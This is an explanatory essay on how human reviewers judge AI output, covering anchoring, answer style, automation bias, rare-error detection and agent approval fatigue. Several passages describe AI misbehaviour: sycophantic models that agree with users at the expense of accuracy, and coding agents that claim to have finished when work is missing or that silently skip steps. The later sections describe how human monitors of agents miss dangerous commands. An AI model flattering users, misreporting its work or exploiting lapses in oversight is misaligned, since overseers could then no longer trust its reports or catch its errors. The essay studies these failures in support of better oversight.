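Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the conclusion, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A reviewer who weighs evidence properly should therefore reach the same final answer whether she first judges the case before or after seeing the AI's output. If the order changes people's final answers, at least one group is weighing the evidence wrongly. People who see the AI's answer first may give it too much weight, or people who answer first may cling to their own answers.

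*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the X-ray, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The group that saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 71 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 percent for the other group. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the group that saw the assessment from the start was more accurate when the AI was right (96 against 94 percent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 against 66 percent). With so few radiologists, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

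The radiologists who answered first then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. Keeping their own answers when the AI flagged a finding was not obviously unreasonable. The AI was right on 94 percent of findings, compared with about 90 percent for the radiologists, but most findings were absent from most dogs, and when the AI flagged one, it was right only 52 percent of the time.

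Answering first does not always protect reviewers from being pulled towards the AI's answer. In an experiment reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third. Of the people who judged the third defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged afterwards. But when those who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2 percent were right, not significantly better than the 34.2 percent in the other group at the same step.

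Only 10 of the 74 early judges ended up with the AI's wrong answer, but another 32 chose "medium". Many reviewers seem to have moved part of the way towards the AI's answer, like the people who watched the wheel, and an experiment that counted only full acceptance would have missed them.

The benefit of answering first lasted longer in an experiment reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In those cases, people who judged first gave the right final answer 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for people who saw the recommendation first. The people who judged first also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (25.8 percent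 compared with 46.8 percent). When the recommendation was good, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2 and 66.2 percent, though the data don't rule out that answering first meaningfully lowers accuracy in these cases. Having to choose a reason may have helped by giving people something to weigh against the AI's argument, but Yan did not test this.

When the AI is better than the reviewer, being pulled towards its answer can help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose with a language model. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who saw it first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored at least as well as either group.

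The trial also revealed a problem with using AI for a second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48 percent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 percent when the model had not seen the doctor's answers. A doctor who takes such agreement as independent confirmation is partly relying on her own opinion repeated back to her.

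Some errors that reviewers share with an AI don't come from seeing its answer first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. Some people saw the AI's verdict with the photographs, while others answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who answered first accepted a wrong verdict in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent for those who saw it immediately. But in another 1.9 percent of decisions, people who answered first made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. Counting every agreement with a wrong verdict as over-reliance would include these cases, even though the reviewers had not seen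 the verdict.

### Has the reviewer moved too far?

To separate anchoring from sensible updating, an experimenter needs to know the reviewer's odds before and after she sees the AI's answer, and how strong that answer is as evidence. The AI's record on similar cases gives the strength, A. The weight she gave the answer is then

β = [ln(odds after) − ln(odds before)] / ln A

In the worked example, double counting raised the odds from 1/3 to 16/3, a factor of 16. Since 16 is 4², β is 2. The reviewer moved too far if β is above 1, and not far enough if it is below 1. Asking for her odds beforehand could make her commit to them, but an experimenter can avoid this by randomly assigning reviewers to judge either without the AI's answer or after seeing it.

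A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with 260 people and nine cases, allows a rough version of this test. The AI was right in two-thirds of the cases, so A was about 2. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly pointed to guilt, people who had not seen the AI's assessment put guilt at 18 out of 100 on average. Evidence of 2 to 1 should raise that to about 31, and those who had seen the assessment averaged 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI wrongly pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the assessment averaged 80. That should fall to about 66, and those who had seen it averaged 71. The wrong assessments made people less accurate, as would happen to anyone who gives a useful AI some weight, but the effect was slightly smaller than the AI's accuracy would justify.

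People changed their judgements much too little when the AI agreed with the witnesses. If the witnesses pointed to guilt, for example, the average should have risen from 78 to about 88, but it rose only to 81. These calculations treat group averages as one person's beliefs. They also treat the AI's assessment as new evidence, though participants may have assumed it came from the same witness statements, and nobody had told them how accurate it was.

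Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a similar pattern in 60,252 pairs of judgments. Their 377 participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw whether an AI classified the person as over 21 and could revise their estimate. They barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a confident opinion and changed them most when it contradicted one. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, if A is 4, someone at 50 percent should move to 80, while someone at 2 percent should move only to about 8. Participants showed the same pattern whether or not they had information about the AI's accuracy, though the paper notes that without this information there is no single correct Bayesian answer to compare with. So one average value of β can hide too much movement in some cases and too little in others. The paper also cites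 earlier research in which radiologists gave AI advice less weight than it deserved.

For numerical estimates, researchers often measure how far people move from their own first estimate towards the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved 0.51 of the way on average, and describes this as moderate anchoring. But if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, moving halfway is best. If the AI is more accurate, 0.51 is too little. Time pressure increased the AI's influence on the final estimate relative to that of the expert's first estimate. That could be anchoring, or hurried experts may have sensibly trusted themselves less.

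The right weight to give an AI's answer also depends on what the reviewer could have known about the AI's accuracy. In an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who saw an AI succeed and fail revised their beliefs about its accuracy by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. A reviewer who learns this slowly will rely too much on an AI that has recently got worse, even if she weighs its answers correctly given her outdated belief about its accuracy.

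The radiology experiment also offers a neater test that doesn't require knowing the AI's accuracy. Radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, and a red triangle appeared whenever it reached 60 percent. The triangle added almost no information to the percentage, so radiologists should have been only slightly more likely to report a finding at 61 percent than one at 59. Among those who saw the AI's assessment from the start, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold. It also jumped by 11 points among those who answered before seeing the assessment, but they had made nearly all their diagnoses before any triangles appeared, so much of that jump probably reflects the X-rays themselves. The difference of 13 points is a better estimate of how much the triangle swayed radiologists beyond the information it added.

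## Do reviewers judge how an answer sounds instead of whether it is right?

The red triangle added almost no information to the percentage beside it, yet it changed what radiologists reported. Written answers contain many signals of this kind. A rater comparing two answers about a tax rule can see at once which is longer, which sounds more confident and which lists sources, but she may need half an hour with the tax code to find out which is right. Attribute substitution predicts that she will rate the answers on those visible qualities while believing she is rating their correctness.

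Most experiments on AI text measure only whether style changes people's judgments, not whether people notice that they are judging style. These experiments therefore can't distinguish attribute substitution from a deliberate decision to rely on style.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) describes its influence on many judgments, including how much people like something and how true a statement seems. In Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". They judged statements true more often when the text was blue or red, which stood out clearly against the white screen, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. Text colour is no evidence about geography, so this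 was a bias, though a small one of about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to take in, has a larger effect of about half a standard deviation.

Making AI answers harder to read would probably waste reviewers' time without helping them find errors. In an experiment with 40 people, those who read the Cognitive Reflection Test in a hard-to-read font solved more of its problems. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists (2016). The hard font slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason.

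### Length and formatting

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. In one set of experiments, people saw a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a sentence stating the answer and the model's confidence in it. They were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

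Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people who saw long explanations had given the right one a higher probability of being correct 54 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for people who saw no explanation and 50 percent for guessing. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do much better. When they overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why longer explanations made them more confident.

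People also favour longer answers when they choose between two. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems each trained the same base model to be an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then asked questions and voted between pairs of anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72 percent of the 999 votes that produced a winner. It won 57 percent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81 percent when more than 6.7 times as long.

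These votes are weaker evidence of bias than the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, because a longer answer may contain more of what the voter wanted. Formatting also affected the votes, but not consistently. In the first round of voting, lists and bold text seemed to matter at least as much as length. In the second, length mattered most and bold text made no difference. A developer who corrects for the features that influenced one group of raters may therefore miss the features that influence the next group.

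### Confident wording

Tom Hosking and two colleagues reported in 2023 that people checking AI text for factual errors noticed fewer when the text was assertive. Later experiments have measured the effect of tone on scrutiny separately from its effect on trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, while the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or invented a detail. The wording ranged from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "it is evident that".

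Confident wording cut the odds that people would report an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording, which would lower a 50 percent chance of reporting one to about 38 percent. People agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much with either wording, so confident wording seems to have discouraged scrutiny without making the conclusion more persuasive. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so people may just have become more reluctant to report errors, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

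The kind of error mattered more than the tone. People reported an error in 69 percent of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound explanations. This fits De Neys's view that people stop to think when two intuitions conflict. A contradiction can prompt a second intuition, but when a step is missing, the reader has no statement to object to.

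### Citations

A citation lets a reviewer check an answer, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The researchers added the citations after the chatbot wrote each answer, so cited answers were no more likely to be right. People still trusted them more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five.

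Some people received citations taken at random from other participants' questions, and they trusted their answers less than people with relevant citations did. But each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. When people looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Bad citations therefore seem to stop raising trust once someone looks at them.

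Even professional evaluation may reward how an answer sounds instead of whether it is right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes three rounds in which evaluators scored AI answers on several criteria. They tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. This is close to attribute substitution, since the evaluators were explicitly told to judge one quality and apparently judged another.

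### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems show users the reasoning they generate before an answer, or a summary of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text resembles human thought closely enough for people to defer to it, even though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affected 752 people's hiring decisions. Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, they had the same information as the AI. For the next 20, they also had a rating of each candidate's personality, the most important of three factors, and they knew that the AI lacked it. For those later candidates, people who saw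 no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw extensive reasoning.

A lack of knowledge can't explain this increase, because participants had better information than the AI. The increase also made them less accurate than they could have been. Having the personality rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without visible reasoning, but by only 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Part of that difference may come from a higher starting point, since the reasoning had slightly helped participants when they and the AI had the same information.

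People without such an advantage may benefit from seeing the reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. With only the answer, participants accepted 60.4 percent of right answers and 54.2 percent of wrong ones. With the full reasoning, they accepted 75.0 percent of right answers and 54.0 percent of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in these figures acceptance rose only for correct answers.

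The study's evidence against one-sided explanations, which another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, is only slightly stronger. Participants who saw these accepted 58.0 percent of wrong answers. Each condition had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so the increase is about four judgments out of 100. Yet participants found one-sided explanations helpful 83 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the model's actual reasoning. Reviewers' opinions of which explanations are helpful are therefore a poor guide to which ones help them catch errors.

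### Agreement and flattery

Readers can more easily tell whether an answer agrees with them than whether it is right. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed which AI answers people preferred and found that, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant, people were more likely to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

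Later studies have let people talk to sycophantic models directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which people rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality than others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many may have knowingly chosen the AI they found most pleasant, rather than misjudged its quality.

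*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. On a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one. When 200 people discussed policy questions with these models, they gave the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other. Making the model more sycophantic than the ordinary version did not increase approval.

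The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so these people were not knowingly rewarding errors. The accurate version may also have disagreed unpleasantly, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement.

In most of these experiments, people judged their own conversations, while hired raters often judge answers to someone else's question. Hired raters have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at a stranger. They may still prefer an answer that repeats the user's mistake because they believe the same thing, but that error comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the same people write the questions and rate the answers. Developers could test this by having both the people who asked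 the questions and independent raters rate the same answers.

### How a rater's taste enters the model

A preference for agreement, length or confidence does more damage when developers train on it. They first show raters pairs of answers and record which one each rater prefers. They then fit a reward model, a second AI model that gives every answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

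P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The record shows only which answer won. If raters prefer an answer partly because it is right and partly because it is long, both qualities raise its score. Finally, developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, this changes the odds of producing A rather than B to

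new odds = old odds × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and 60 percent of the time raters prefer an answer that accepts the mistake over one that corrects it. The difference in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model accepted the mistake 20 percent of the time before training, it will accept it 27 percent of the time afterward when β is 1, and 65 percent of the time when β is 5.

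The same process reduces sycophancy when raters value correctness more than agreement. To see how often it increases or reduces sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that accepted the error had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

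Developers have seen the problem outside experiments. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that the flattery came from giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

The second round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that training on votes can do more than make answers longer. Each AI system received the votes on its own model's answers and had three more days to improve the model. One system lengthened its model's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model nearly caught up with a reference model, even after a statistical adjustment for style. Many of its earlier answers had been very short, so voters probably had good reason to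 want more. Another system cut its model's median answer from 519 to 305 tokens, and the model stayed near the top. But across the ten models, changes in people's ratings had no clear relationship with changes in ability test scores, so developers can't assume that a model people like more has become more capable.

### When is style good evidence?

Careful authors tend to write clearly and cite their sources, so readers have some reason to trust clear writing. Christian Unkelbach argues in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people treat fluency, or how easily they process a statement, as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two usually go together. When he reversed this relationship in a learning phase, people's judgments reversed too. What they learned from statements that varied in colour contrast also carried over to statements that were easy to process because they had seen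 them before. Reviewers could presumably unlearn a misleading cue in the same way, but only if they found out which answers were right, which they seldom do.

Even a weak cue can be worth following. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the figures imply that the AI was right about 55 percent of the time when participants found its reasoning helpful and 44 percent of the time when they didn't. They accepted 87 percent of the answers in the first case and 36 percent in the second. This looks like an overreaction, but they earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Someone with no other evidence would have done best to accept every answer in the first case and reject every answer in the second. (Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.)

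The link between style and accuracy weakens when good style becomes easy to produce. Few people can write a clear, detailed explanation of a tax rule without understanding it, but a language model can write one just as fluently when it has the rule wrong. Fluency may then still help a rater tell a strong model from a weak one, but be almost no help in judging which of two answers from the same model is right. Training can weaken the link further by rewarding the style itself, and may also make wrong answers more convincing. A model's agreement with the reader stops being useful evidence when the model adapts to the reader's opinion, as it did for the doctors who showed the model their own diagnoses first.

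Developers can also make an answer's wording a better guide to whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people could. They then looked only at people's judgments of answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model was likely to be wrong. For these answers, people estimated the model's chance of being right more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could know that the model was probably wrong without knowing which answer was correct.

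## Why do reviewers miss errors when the AI is usually right?

When a model flags its output as uncertain, the reviewer has a reason to look closely. Usually she has no such reason, because most of the output is right and the mistakes come without warning. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, found this problem in aircraft cockpits decades before anyone supervised a coding agent. They called it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

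*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75 percent of the pilots followed it. Among pilots with a paper checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine. Automation therefore explains the 50-percentage-point gap, and the rest of the errors would probably have happened anyway.

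Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who doesn't notice the plane drifting from its planned altitude, though the altimeter shows it. A programmer who approves a harmful command makes an error of commission. A programmer who doesn't notice that an agent skipped a step without mentioning it makes an error of omission, which may be harder to avoid because there is no request to examine.

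Mosier and colleagues thought that pilots used the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Other researchers blame too much trust in the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues use this disagreement to distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Both explanations have some support. Linda Skitka found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed the machine when the contrary evidence was easy to see. Their beliefs mattered much less when they had to find the evidence themselves. Telling reviewers how often an AI errs may therefore do little for those who never look at the evidence that would reveal the error.

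Following the machine is not always a bias, because deferring can be sensible when the machine is more reliable than the evidence against it. And if all the instruments had been consistent with the faulty checklist, a pilot who followed it would just have been unlucky.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (*AI & Society*, 2025). In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's help. When the AI's prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 46 percent, depending on their experience. Another study found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm it had raised, which fits the worry about omissions. But three studies found no automation bias. In one of these, people mostly followed advice that matched their stereotypes.

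These studies most often measured how frequently people agreed with wrong recommendations. As in the anchoring experiments, this measure counts sensible deference and missing knowledge as bias. Some experiments also used error rates far higher than a useful product would have. In one study of heart tracings, half of the automated diagnoses were wrong, so it provides little evidence about how a reviewer performs when one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong.

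### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might miss an error. She may have low sensitivity (d′), meaning she has trouble telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or a high threshold, meaning an action has to look very suspicious before she refuses it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that accuracy and agreement with the AI can stay the same while the threshold moves, so these usual measures are not enough. Two reviewers may make the same number of mistakes, though one lets harmful actions through and the other blocks harmless ones.

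The standard model gives every action a level of suspicion, x. For harmless actions, x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For harmful ones it varies around d′ with the same spread. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to find the best threshold from the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of harmful cases and the costs of the two kinds of error. If correct decisions cost nothing, she should refuse an action when

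L(x) > (harmless actions / harmful actions) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where L(x) is how many times more likely that level of suspicion is for a harmful action than for a harmless one. With a sensitivity of 2, L(x) is e^(2x − 2).

Suppose an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer's sensitivity is 2. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at x = 1. With that threshold, she catches about 8 of the harmful actions and refuses about 157 harmless ones. If she only wants to minimize mistakes, both kinds of error count equally, and the right-hand side of the rule is 990/10, or 99. Her threshold should then rise to about 3.3, where she catches about 1 harmful action.

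| What the reviewer does | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Total mistakes | Total cost if a miss costs 99 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| Uses the threshold with fewest mistakes (3.3) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 894 |
| Uses the neutral threshold (1) | 8.4 | 157 | 159 | 314 |

An employer who scores reviewers by their share of correct decisions therefore rewards them for missing nine harms out of ten. A reviewer could miss that many while paying full attention to every action, because the misses result from the goal she was given. Someone who approved everything without reading it would score almost as well.

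If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side of the rule is 1 and the neutral threshold is best again. That ratio is not extreme, because if refusing a harmless command wastes one minute, a miss has to waste only 99 minutes to reach it, and a deleted database or a leaked password can easily take longer to fix. When the ratio is above 99, a programmer with this sensitivity should refuse more than 165 requests in 1,000, which hardly anyone would put up with.

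*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take an AI's advice. A neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but if the AI is more accurate, the person does better by leaning towards accepting its advice. Both findings are about the accuracy of the final answers, so they have the same limitation as the employer's score. A policy that gives the most right answers may still let through the few errors that matter most.

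### Do people miss rare errors?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, and misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it with letters on a screen, X-rayed luggage, mammograms and road hazards.

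Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting a target were higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones and usable data were available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. Still, a higher threshold is the right adjustment under signal detection theory for someone who wants to make few mistakes. Payoffs also matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weakened the effect.

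The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some experiments, people who sorted images into categories without feedback did the opposite, broadening their idea of a target as targets became rarer. If reviewers of AI behave similarly, a programmer who sees his project still running after each approval should become more lenient. A rater who never learns whether she was right might not become more lenient, and might even start objecting to harmless answers as the model improves.

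Mind wandering may explain some of the misses, along with a higher threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After one in four displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses the rarity of the target explained little more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

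Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, because the models without such an effect fitted the data only slightly better. They also gave participants no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found the smaller shift in threshold without feedback, so a higher threshold and mind wandering may each explain misses in different settings. Experimenters can tell them apart by counting false alarms, because a higher threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms, whereas the people whose minds wandered made more of both.

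Reviewers may miss errors because they have raised their threshold for flagging one or because their attention has drifted, and the difference matters for blame and for design. Raising the threshold can be sensible when errors are rare and the scoring rule is poor. Drifting attention is a failure of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, and a better scoring rule may not fix it. Planting errors for reviewers to find might help with either problem, though *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that false alarms also rose when Wolfe's group added bursts of frequent targets.

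### What do approval rates show?

Coding agents make long runs of requests that, like bags at an airport, are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and warns of approval fatigue. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97 percent and takes this as a sign that many users approve reflexively.

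A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show whether she is catching harmful requests. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a reviewer refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97 percent. She may have caught all 10 and refused 20 others because she preferred a different approach. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2, she would catch about 5, and if she refused at random, she would usually catch none.

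The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a command to list some files, so the difference in rejection rates may reflect how often each deserves rejection, as well as how closely people read it.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable from the material available to it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to check than a programmer at work. (Anthropic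 was making the case for replacing manual approval with that automated check.)

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning that the prompts were usually harmless. The refusal rate for harmless commands would help separate the two explanations. Suppose testers refused 3 percent of harmless commands early on, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones, would then have been about 0.9. If their sensitivity stayed the same and only their threshold for refusing rose, they should have refused about 0.5 percent of harmless commands by the end. If they had stopped paying attention, that rate need not have fallen so far. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused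 harmless commands.

Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that they interrupt in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A programmer who has stopped reading approval prompts may still be watching the results and stepping in when something looks wrong. That works for mistakes he can reverse, such as a bad design choice, but it is too late once a password has leaked.

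### What do developers say they are doing?

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said the same, which was not significantly lower than for other developers. General carelessness therefore does not explain this well, since many of these developers are careful about code.

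Reviewers may put their effort where they expect to find mistakes. Forty-one percent of the developers often see an agent say it has finished when parts are missing or broken, so reading the code often turns up problems. Harmful commands are presumably much rarer. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of their results don't fit it well. Developers on safety-critical systems, who have the most to lose, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

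Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, but it evidently isn't enough to make people check. These figures are all self-reported, and approving something without close review is not in itself a mistake.

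In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise agents. Few watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They usually gave it small tasks and inspected the result, sometimes by skimming. Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does.

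The interviews support that view more in some cases than in others. One developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where errors would do little harm, while another read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Both choices fit the rule for thresholds, under which scrutiny should match the stakes. Another developer trusted an agent's use of a library because he had never used it himself, so he had nothing to check the code against. One took agreement between two different agents as extra assurance, which is reasonable only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes. Interviews can reveal these reasons, but not how many errors each habit let through.

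### What happens when reviewers stop practising?

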